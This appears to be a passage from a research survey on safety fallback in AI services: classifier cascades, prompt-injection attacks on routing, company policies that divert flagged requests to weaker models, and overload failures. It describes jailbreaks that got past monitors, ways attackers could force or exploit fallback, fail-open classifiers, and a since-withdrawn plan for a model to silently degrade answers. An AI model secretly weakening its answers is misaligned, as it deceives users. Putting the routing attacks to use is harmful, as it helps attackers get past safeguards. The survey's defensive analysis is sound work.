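Recognition was easy to manipulate. An attacker who knew the target could cut the share of attacks that GPT-5.4 openly recognised from 22.6 to 3.0 percent by choosing among published attacks. The effect on the whole system depended on which model was the fallback. Across five models, an attacker who picked the attack that worked best on the first model lowered the system's harm by 5 to 11 percentage points, because one of the fallback models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was vulnerable to the standard attack but resisted the alternatives. Without Sonnet 4.6 in the pool, the same strategy raised harm by 2 to 9 points. An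 attacker who also knew the fallback model raised it by 3 to 12 points, though the lowest of these estimates could be due to chance.

Two of the five models never openly recognised an attack and a third almost never did, so the fallback model handled 94 to 98 percent of the tasks. A company that tested only how often its first model spotted attacks would have learned very little about how safe this system was.

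Cascades on AgentDojo depended just as heavily on one model, the cheap one. Bhatti and Vaddina found 13 cascades that remained useful and caused less harm than the alternatives at the same planned budget. In 12 of them, the improvement came from having a good cheap model, and escalation contributed almost nothing. That model, Meta-SecAlign, had been trained by its developers to resist hidden instructions, and it caused no harm on these tests even when an attacker could force every request onto it. In the remaining cascade, where the cheap model was Command R+, the same attacker would have raised harm from 0.3 to 5.9 percent. A cheap model that can withstand all of the hostile traffic therefore protects much better than a rule for when to escalate.

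### Safety classifiers arranged as cascades

Services can also use a cascade in the safety filter that triggers a fallback. Running a large classifier on every request is expensive, so a small one can handle most requests and pass on the difficult ones. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this with the one-billion and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a classifier catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms.

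On their main test set, the small classifier scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A system combining the two, with perfect choices about when to use the large one, would have scored 0.81 while using it on only 5 percent of items. This ideal system would outperform the large classifier alone because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong.

A common way to decide is to consult the large classifier whenever the small one is uncertain. If the small classifier puts the probability of harm at p, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

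H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 when the small classifier is certain and 1 when p is 50 percent. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so an item goes to the large classifier only if p is between about 11 and 89 percent. If the small classifier wrongly puts a harmful request at 5 percent, the request never reaches the large one. H also doesn't measure whether the large classifier would do any better.

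SafeRoute replaces this rule with a small network that takes the small classifier's internal activity as input. It learns to pick out the items that the small classifier gets wrong and the large one gets right. The network's F1 score on this task averaged 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for the entropy rule. Standard methods of correcting the small classifier's confidence made the entropy rule worse, and the most widely used one lowered its score to 0.17.

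The learned network was still not reliable on unfamiliar data. Four of the six test sets came from sources it had not trained on. It beat the entropy rule on three of them, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset it scored 0.35 to the rule's 0.42, and it lost there again with a different large classifier. Lee and colleagues warn that its choices depend heavily on how well the training data covers borderline cases. They also found that persuasion attacks, the kind that worked well against Fable 5.1, needed the large classifier most often.

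A cascade of classifiers can also have its second stage check only what the first has flagged, as in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a harmful request that the first stage missed. If each stage correctly identifies 95 percent of the harmful requests it checks, the two together catch only about 90 percent. The rest don't trigger a fallback, so they go to the primary model.

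### What replayed answers can't show

Bhatti and Vaddina worked from logged results, as most studies of routers do. Researchers record how each model answers each request, then look up the answer from the model a router would have chosen. This works for single questions, which are the same whichever model answers them, but not for an agent that changes models partway through a task, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

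Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how misleading replays of such switches are. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, first worked on software problems. She then restored the environment to its state 30 or 70 percent of the way through each attempt and let the other model take over. For comparison, she also restarted each attempt with the same model. The table shows how much of the original log still matched what happened after the restart.

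| Switch | Point in the task | Still valid after a switch | Still valid with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 39% | 86% |

After an early switch, the new model usually chose a different action at the first step. Even without a switch, the small model often behaved differently when it ran again from the same point, so the log predicted its behavior imperfectly.

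Gonuguntla then used each model's own logged attempt to predict how the switched attempts would end. The predictions were right at least 97 percent of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. They missed all three successes and wrongly predicted success for two attempts that failed. Predicting failure every time would have been right about those two.

After a switch to the smaller model, whether early or late, the agent also failed the one problem that the larger model had solved in that set of runs. None of the 359 same-model restarts changed an outcome. This is weak evidence about how often a switch ruins a task, because there were so few successes and both models were small by commercial standards. The evidence that logs stop matching reality after a switch is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds.

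The simulated system in which the fallback model decided the outcome has the same problem. Bhatti and Vaddina assumed that the first model would show signs of recognising an attack before it did anything harmful, and that the fallback model would start the task from scratch. In a live service, the first model may already have sent an email or changed a file, and the fallback model may inherit its half-finished plan.

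Logs also contain a fixed set of requests, whereas a real attacker can see which model answered, reword the request and try again. Bhatti and Vaddina found no study that tested switching models partway through a task while the agent was under attack. Live services already switch models mid-task, as when a task moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

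## How AI companies use fallback for flagged requests

Anthropic and OpenAI pick the fallback model in advance and use classifiers only to decide when to switch to it. The experimental routers instead tried to predict which model would handle each flagged request most safely. Both companies have described their rules in some detail and released a few figures on false alarms, but neither has published how often the fallback model helps an attacker with the requests it receives.

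### One request at Anthropic

Anthropic's classifiers check everything Fable 5.1 reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services, and any of it can trigger a block. For example, if a programmer asks the model to find out why a web service keeps crashing, and one of the files it opens contains code left over from an attack, the request could be blocked even though the programmer typed nothing suspicious.

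The classifier may block the request before Fable 5.1 starts its answer or partway through. The service then runs the request again on Opus 4.8, tells the programmer about the switch and labels the new answer. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the programmer changes the model back by hand. Even then, the file is still in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before retrying. If Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, the programmer has to reword it. Constellation Research quoted almost the same rules from Anthropic in June 2026, so the sequence has hardly changed since launch.

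One false alarm can affect many answers. If the classifier wrongly flags the fifth of 20 requests and the programmer never switches back, Opus 4.8 writes 16 of the 20 answers. Counting the sessions that include a fallback therefore doesn't measure how much of the work the weaker model did.

An attacker could in principle exploit the switch by planting alarming text on a web page, so that someone else's agent falls back to a model that is easier to manipulate. The attacker would gain little with Fable 5, because Anthropic rated Fable 5's underlying model and Opus 4.8 as broadly comparable at resisting malicious attacks on agents. The danger would be greater in a service that fell back to a model like Haiku 4.5, which followed hidden instructions far more often than newer models.

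### Different fallback models for different topics

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, every visible fallback went to Opus 4.8. The rules now depend on the topic and the model the user chose.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Building frontier language models | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, for most requests | Hidden limits, no switch | Opus 4.8 |
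| Fable 5 and 5.1, by September 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5, for dual-use requests | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5, for dual-use requests | Opus 5 | Blocked |

"Dual-use" here means work that could be used for either medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to September 1. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same two main fallback models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

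The original plan, described in the system card for Fable 5, was for Anthropic's apps to send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model. All flagged requests would then have moved to Opus 5 and later to Opus 5.5 as those models came out. Instead, Anthropic moved only the biology requests, and only as far as Opus 5.

Anthropic says Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 came closer to Fable 5, so it has similar biology classifiers and hands flagged requests down to Opus 5. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both hand down requests to write exploits, test networks by attacking them, or search compiled programs for flaws, but both will still scan source code for vulnerabilities.

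Anthropic therefore chooses fallback models based on how dangerous their skills are in a given field. Using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests prevents the fallback's hacking ability from growing with each release, but Opus 4.8 also falls further behind newer models at legitimate security work. In Franco's tests, it was also much easier to jailbreak on cybersecurity than either Fable model.

Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Fable 5's underlying model at reproducing known flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore went too far when it reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive.

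### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had a fourth set of safeguards, covering work on the most advanced language models, that didn't switch models or notify anyone. Willison (2026) quoted the system card's description of them. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

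Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers, and thought Anthropic should drop the restricted category altogether. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for this work while holding others back, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

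Within two days of launch, Anthropic dropped the secrecy around its restriction but kept the restriction itself. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's statement, which apologised and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

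In the statement, Anthropic also argued for hiding the safeguards. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests and raise very few false alarms. In another part of the statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would cause more false alarms until it improved the classifiers.

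Disclosing a fallback can reduce the harm from each false alarm, even when it makes false alarms more common. When the restriction was hidden, an engineer who got a poor answer could not tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary error, and so had no reason to appeal or try another model. With a labelled fallback, the engineer at least knows to check the answer more carefully.

### What developers have to set up

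In Anthropic's app, a fallback model can answer a flagged request. The API, which developers use to build the models into their own products, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers who want a fallback must write code to retry the request or ask Anthropic's servers to retry it. Like any refusal, blocking the request carries less misuse risk than the app's fallback.

According to Anthropic's billing guide, the server option at first covered only the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, which explains a discount on retries, now lists both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted replacements for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If a developer chooses Opus 5 for every flagged request, Opus 5's classifiers may block the cybersecurity requests again.

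A program that checks only for errors could mistake a refusal for a finished answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response instead of an error, with a separate field giving the reason. The mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5 also have classifiers that can decline a request, so the problem isn't limited to the largest models.

A refusal by the model itself does not cause a switch. For example, Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI, falls back only after a safety classifier has declined the request. It then tries up to three fallback models in order and reports a refusal if they all decline. If Fable 5 refuses a harmful request before any classifier flags it, the weaker model never receives the request, which should keep some of the most obvious attacks away from that model. However, each additional model in the chain gives a flagged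 request another chance to be answered.

Switching also makes models harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 during Agents' Last Exam, a separate log entry recorded the change, but the response itself did not. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers towards Fable 5's scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's results from different testers may therefore reflect different mixtures of models.

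### Codex and the older GPT-5.2

OpenAI adopted fallback for flagged hacking requests four months before Fable 5 came out. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, describes the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the coding model reached that level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect conversations about cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model to judge whether their content is harmful or risky. It uses the results to send some high-risk traffic to less capable models, track accounts and look for serious threats. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that the fallback model is GPT-5.2 and that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, shows the user a notice. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*, an automated summary of OpenAI's documentation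 from July, also names GPT-5.2 as the fallback.

OpenAI published error rates for the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set of examples, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.

| What it checked | Risky items it caught | Flagged items that were really risky |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63 percent of the prompts the safeguard flagged were false alarms, as were 76 percent of the responses it flagged. It also missed 22 percent of the risky prompts, which would have stayed with the stronger model unless another safeguard caught them. These rates could be better or worse in real use, where many more cases are easy to classify but probably a much smaller share are risky.

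In 1,375 hours, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks that got past the monitor. AISI developed one in about 10 hours that succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. When such a jailbreak works, the monitor doesn't flag the request, so it isn't sent to the fallback model.

GPT-5.2 may have been a sensible choice for the requests that the monitor catches. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Thinking, the model's reasoning version, followed the company's cybersecurity policy slightly more often than GPT-5.3-Codex did. If GPT-5.2-Thinking answers the rerouted requests, it probably complies with harmful ones no more often than GPT-5.3-Codex would, and the switch lowers expected harm as long as its answers are less useful to an attacker.

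It is unclear how much less useful the fallback model is. GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of that model, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on professional hacking puzzles and scored 87 percent on exploiting flaws in web applications, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. It fell short of the "High" level because it could not operate consistently enough. As with Opus 4.8, the switch probably hinders long attacks more than single tasks.

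### Retrying with a faster model

When a request to one of the stronger versions of GPT-5.6 needs another safety check, OpenAI tells the user that the check may take extra time and lets them either wait or send the same request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model. If the user waits, they see the stronger model's reply if it passes the check. If it fails, they see only a notice that the content can't be shown. OpenAI promises that this control never switches models without telling the user.

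Requests to Luna skip the additional checks. This lets honest programmers avoid a delay, but it also lets an attacker avoid a check that is still under way. OpenAI notes that its usage policies and other safeguards still apply. The safety of the arrangement then depends on how much harm Luna can do and how well those other safeguards work, and OpenAI's help page gives no figures on either.

If a user makes many risky requests, OpenAI may also temporarily check everything they send to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology. New risky activity extends the period of checking. This slows down attackers who try many versions of a jailbreak, but it may also delay a security professional's unrelated requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

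Developers who use OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models through its API can get error messages and temporarily lose access instead of being switched to a weaker model, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation because of one person's requests. If it has, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after warnings and a human review.

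### How often the filters fire

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions comes from early data at the launch of Fable 5, before the company changed the classifiers. It is also an average over all users, including those who never ask about biology or security. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity work, which is consistent with Vals AI's finding that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and security questions it was asked.

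Anthropic calls the harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution its "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch so that harmful requests would be harder to disguise. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and serious harm begins at 80. If the filter blocks everything above 75, a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score by 6 points can get it through. If the filter blocks everything above 50, the disguise has to lower the score by at least 30. A weaker disguise will only let through requests that were probably harmless. However, the larger margin also sends every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80 to the fallback model.

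The margin in cybersecurity grew again when Fable 5 returned on July 1, after its June suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report, and warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch. It asked internal and outside experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. The updated version reached Anthropic's own products on August 6 and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often either version missed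 it.

The update's effect on the overall fallback rate depends on what share of fallbacks concerned biology, which Anthropic has not disclosed. Suppose 4 percent of sessions fell back before the update. The rate would drop to 2.3 percent if half of those fallbacks were about biology, but only to about 3.7 percent if a tenth were.

Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and language-model classifiers block before any output, to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive. It does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. Anthropic explains that the categories it charges for had the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026, so the rate in cybersecurity must have been higher. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the unfinished answer and separately for the fallback model's answer, although a credit covers some of the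 cost of reprocessing the conversation.

Broad filters also let Anthropic release Fable 5 earlier. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Fallback should therefore be compared with a delayed release as well as an unguarded one. It lowers the risk of misuse in the fields it covers compared with releasing Fable 5 unguarded. But releasing the model with fallback, rather than waiting for the August update, exposed the public to whatever the classifiers missed in the five to six weeks before the update, while also letting people do useful work with the model in that time.

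### Blocking, pausing and verified access

Anthropic blocks some requests without falling back to a weaker model. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, such as requests to repeat it word for word, though users can still ask either model to explain an answer. Anthropic does not explain why these requests get no fallback. One plausible reason is that few honest users need a verbatim copy of a model's reasoning, so a fallback answer would help few of them, while giving people trying to copy Anthropic's models material from another valuable model.

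Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The user can then edit the message and try again on the same model, or send it unchanged to a weaker one. This suits someone who would rather reword a wrongly flagged message than continue a long task with a different model. Pausing does little to stop an attacker, who can choose the weaker model manually.

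Verified access deals with false alarms by checking the person as well as the request. OpenAI announced such a programme for security professionals in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The announcement gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone repairing the software or someone planning to attack it. A classifier often can't distinguish the two from the request alone, but proof of identity and employment might help.

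Anthropic runs similar programmes for security teams and life scientists. By November 2026, security teams could apply for stronger abilities on models including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Verification is much better than fallback for these users, because a weaker model often can't do their work. But verified access is also a valuable target for attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious user might pass its vetting, or return under a new identity after a ban, so it continues to monitor people after vetting them.

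Verification can't replace fallback for everyone. A student with a question about viruses, or a programmer whose files happen to contain attack code, is unlikely to apply for a professional programme. A labelled answer from Opus, though weaker, will usually be more useful to them than no answer.

### Harm on the diverted requests

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the figures needed to judge whether these systems reduce harm: what share of diverted requests comes from people seeking to do harm, how often the fallback model helps those people, and how useful that help is. Trigger rates measure only how many people the switch affects.

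The companies test their fallback models separately. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 usually responded safely to single harmful requests and seldom refused harmless ones. In longer conversations it performed about as well as Opus 4.8, but when the aim was to reduce the harm from something a person was already doing, its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. These results come from standard test sets, which contain far less virology and toxicology than the requests that Fable 5's classifiers divert to Opus 5.

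Anthropic probably has the data to measure the harm directly, because it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, although some business customers can use Fable 5.2 without this retention. OpenAI also sends flagged Codex sessions for further automated analysis, and people review some of the most serious cases.

Reviewers could estimate the share of fallback conversations that are harmful from a modest random sample. If they read 2,000 conversations and judged 20 harmful, their estimate would be 1 percent, with a margin of roughly half a percentage point either way. Twenty cases would be too few to measure how often the fallback model complied with harmful requests, so the reviewers would need a second sample weighted towards the requests that the classifiers scored as most dangerous. To estimate the effect of the switch, they could run those requests on the primary model in a closed test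 and compare the answers.

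## Why backup systems fail when all traffic moves to them

A safety fallback moves only a small share of sessions to the fallback model. When the primary model breaks down or its developer withdraws it, all the traffic moves at once and may overload the fallback model. An overloaded model may answer hardly anyone, and the classifiers that check its traffic can become overloaded too. Engineers have dealt with this kind of overload in databases and websites for decades.

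### How retries multiply an overload

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, calls overload the most common cause of failures that spread through a system. In its example, one group of servers handles 1,000 requests per second until a second group fails and its traffic raises the load to 1,200. The first group's servers then run short of memory or processing time, some crash, and the group answers well under the 1,000 requests per second it handled before.

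Automatic retries add to the load. Suppose a fallback model can serve 1,000 requests per second and suddenly faces 1,400, and that the users' software retries each failed request up to twice. Let f be the probability that an attempt fails. A request fails for good only if all three attempts fail, which has probability f³. The model still answers 1,000 of the 1,400 requests, so

1 − f³ = 1000 / 1400

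and f is about 0.66. The number of attempts settles at 1,400 × (1 + f + f²), or about 2,930 per second. The retries have more than doubled the traffic without getting a single extra person an answer.

That calculation assumes failed attempts use no capacity, but even turning a request away uses some. If each failure uses a tenth as much as an answer, the model answers only about 740 requests per second.

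| | Attempts per second | Share that fail | Requests answered per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries, failures cost nothing | 1,400 | 29% | 1,000 |
| Two retries, failures cost nothing | 2,930 | 66% | 1,000 |
| No retries, failures cost a tenth of an answer | 1,400 | 32% | 956 |
| Two retries, failures cost a tenth of an answer | 3,340 | 78% | 740 |

Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. In an example from Google, three layers each try four times, so one user click can produce 64 attempts on the database.

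### Overloads that outlast their cause

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. The engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the paper but thought it overstated the idea's novelty, since the problem was already well known in control engineering, health care and other fields (Brooker, 2021).

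In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) extended the theory and looked for real cases. Their conference slides give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. Interference from other software cuts its capacity to 600, requests start to time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load is still 1,400, so the service stays overloaded.

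The paper also gives a formula for the load below which a service is certain to recover by itself:

safe load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. For the fallback model above, two retries can triple the load, so the safe load is at most 333 requests per second. Suppose the primary model returns and takes back most of its traffic, leaving the fallback model with 500 requests per second. If every attempt times out after using its full share of capacity, those requests still produce 1,500 attempts per second, so the fallback model could stay overloaded even though it receives only half its rated load in new requests.

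Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, some of them only plausible cases, then added one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. The outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of them. In more than half, engineers had to shed load, which means deliberately rejecting or slowing requests. That last figure partly reflects the search method, which used load shedding as one of the signs of a metastable failure. Public reports also tend to cover severe outages, so the survey can't show how often a sudden shift in traffic causes a metastable failure.

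### The argument over fallback

Amazon engineers almost never use fallback. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson explains why, with an outage from about 2001 as his main example. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which each web server read from a local cache of recent results. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once.

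The database locked up and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped working worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

Gabrielson concludes from cases like this that a backup path runs so rarely that its faults can stay hidden for years, until the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. It is hard to test because the conditions that trigger it, such as many machines failing together, are hard to reproduce. It can also spread a failure to systems that were working. He asks why a company would switch to something worse when things are already going wrong. In a 2019 blog post, Gabrielson traces the article to "Modes Considered Harmful", an internal document he wrote in 2006.

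Google's chapter is more favourable to fallback. Its list of defences against overload puts serving lower-quality results that take less computation second, after load testing. Under this approach, which Google calls graceful degradation, a search engine might search only the data it holds in memory, or rank results with a faster, less accurate method. But Google shares some of Gabrielson's worries. It warns that code which never runs often doesn't work, and that a complicated system may switch to degraded results when it shouldn't. DoorDash, a delivery company, also recommends backup paths, because retrying or choosing another server doesn't help when the connection itself is broken.

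The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's fallback replaced an operation with a more demanding one, so it added work during a failure, while Google's examples reduce the work per request. AWS itself recommends graceful degradation, in guidance that lists Gabrielson's article as further reading.

Whether a small language model can take over all the traffic depends on the machines it runs on. If it runs on the machines the large model was using, the service can handle more requests than before, because each answer needs less computing power. If it runs on its own small group of machines, sized for a few percent of the traffic, the full traffic would overload it, as happened with Amazon's database.

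Gabrielson also distinguishes fallback, which uses a different mechanism, from failover, which uses another copy of the same thing. Evidence that failover works doesn't fully apply to fallback. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's AI services over three months. About 60 percent were failures in the software that runs the models, and about 40 percent of those were timeouts. Engineers ended many incidents by rerouting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity. About 96 percent of incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which a service offers a model, so engineers could usually send requests to a healthy copy of the model, which they can't do when the model has been withdrawn.

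### Why language models are especially exposed

When a server accepts a request for a language model, the amount of work the request will take is unknown. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) notes that the length of an answer is unknown until the model has finished writing it. Until then, the request occupies memory on an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. That memory holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word.

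Servers also keep these results between the turns of a conversation, in a prompt cache. Huang and Liu (2026) found in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* that, midway through a long session, a model took about 0.15 seconds to read the latest message if the earlier text was in the cache and about 2 seconds if it wasn't. The stored results are specific to one model, so a conversation that moves to a fallback model starts with almost nothing in the cache. After a mass switch, every conversation in progress needs the slow processing at the same time.

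Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests in which simulated agents worked through long sessions. Both tests in a pair had the same basic traffic, about 70 percent of what the server could sustain, but one also had five minutes of extra arrivals. In 9 pairs, only the server with the extra arrivals got stuck in a slow state. The share of text it could reuse from its cache fell from about 95 percent to about 10 percent and stayed there, and its output fell by more than half. Slower answers kept more sessions open, and those sessions pushed one another's text out of the cache, which slowed answers further. In two other pairs, the server got stuck in both tests, so long sessions can cause this failure even without a burst.

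In one of five further tests, emptying the cache caused a lasting failure without any extra traffic. A mass switch combines an empty cache with a surge in traffic, which should be worse than either alone, but these experiments didn't test that combination.

*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loop on different hardware. After arrivals doubled for ten minutes, useful output for sessions that began in the following hour was about 88 percent lower than without the surge. The usual measures of load gave little warning because the server had been using only a twelfth of its capacity for reading prompts before the surge. Requests waiting to start made the problem worse by reserving two thirds of the memory needed for writing answers. In a related test, ending the sessions left over from a burst restored service within two minutes.

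Those experiments did not include retries, but *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) did. Its simulated users gave up after 120 seconds and tried again up to three times. Traffic ran at 60 percent of capacity except during a 107-second surge to 2.7 times capacity. In the 12 minutes after the surge, the server worked at nearly full speed but finished none of the newly arriving requests before the users stopped waiting.

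Stopping work on abandoned requests didn't restore service in any test. Each retry joined the back of a queue about two minutes long, so it typically reached the front less than half a second before its deadline.

After a smaller surge of 1.5 times capacity, however, all three models recovered despite the retries. That surge left a backlog of about 54 seconds' work, well within the time users would wait, while the larger surge left about 182 seconds. Every second, the fallback model in the worked example falls behind by 400 requests, or 0.4 seconds of work. If it queues everything and users wait 120 seconds, its operators have about five minutes before the backlog reaches that limit.

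Five minutes is not long to find more accelerators and start the model on them. *OServe* (2026) reports that reloading a model took more than 50 seconds in its tests, and that a faster method cut this to about 10 seconds. Those times apply to machines a company already has, and during a shortage it may have none to spare.

Switching models can also cause failures unrelated to capacity. Developers write prompts and tool descriptions for a particular model, and another model may format its answers differently or call the tools incorrectly. If the surrounding software rejects such an answer and tries again, the retries add to the load.

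Some systems lower the quality of service under heavy load without switching models. *MorphServe* (2025) describes a server that swaps some of a model's layers for lower-precision versions during a surge and restores them afterwards. *Niyama* (2025) describes one that keeps the model intact and delays less important requests. Neither server sends a conversation to a model with different training. Lower precision did little damage to refusals in the one small model described earlier, but a company that swaps layers this way would need to test both accuracy and refusals at every precision it serves.

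### When safety checks can't keep up

A safety classifier also has limited capacity. When more requests arrive than it can check, the service must either hold back the excess (failing closed) or let some through unchecked (failing open).

Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and can check 1,000 requests per second, but 1,400 arrive each second. If the service fails open, letting the excess through unchecked, 29 percent of requests skip the classifier and the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 5 to 32 percent. If the service chooses which requests to skip at random, an attacker who sends the same request ten times has about a 97 percent chance that at least one copy goes unchecked. Attackers could also cause the overload by flooding the service with harmless requests.

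If the service fails closed, 400 people per second get no answer. Many will retry, and the extra requests can overload the classifier just as redirected traffic can overload the fallback model.

Engineers tend to design systems to fail open. Google advises companies to test that losing a noncritical component, such as a search engine's spelling suggestions, doesn't interfere with the main service, and to consider limiting how long servers wait for such components. This is sensible for spelling suggestions, but a team that also treats its safety classifier as noncritical has decided, perhaps without noticing, to serve unchecked answers during an overload.

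An overloaded service with a two-stage classifier, such as Fable 5's for cybersecurity, could skip the slower second stage and block everything the first stage flags. This would cause more false alarms but wouldn't let more harmful requests through. However, if the service sends flagged requests to a fallback model, every extra false alarm adds to that model's load.

If OpenAI's extra safety checks take longer, more people will probably switch to GPT-5.6 Luna to skip them, including people the checks would have stopped.

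### A real failover procedure

GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, publishes the instructions its engineers follow when an AI provider fails. GitLab's *AI Gateway* covers features such as its chat assistant. The list of models is part of the deployed software, so changing it normally means editing the code and redeploying it, which takes 30 to 60 minutes. In an emergency, an engineer can override the list in 2 to 5 minutes by changing a protected setting and rerunning the final step of the latest deployment to apply it.

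The engineer has to choose the latest deployment because, according to the instructions, rerunning an older one installs an older version of the software, which could undo security fixes. An engineer in a hurry could choose an older deployment by mistake and reopen a vulnerability while restoring the service. If a company stores its filters and standing instructions with the software that selects the model, a rollback could bring back old versions of those safeguards as well as an old model.

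The example in the instructions moves requests from Google's cloud to Amazon's but keeps the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is failover in Gabrielson's terms, and it should change the answers very little.

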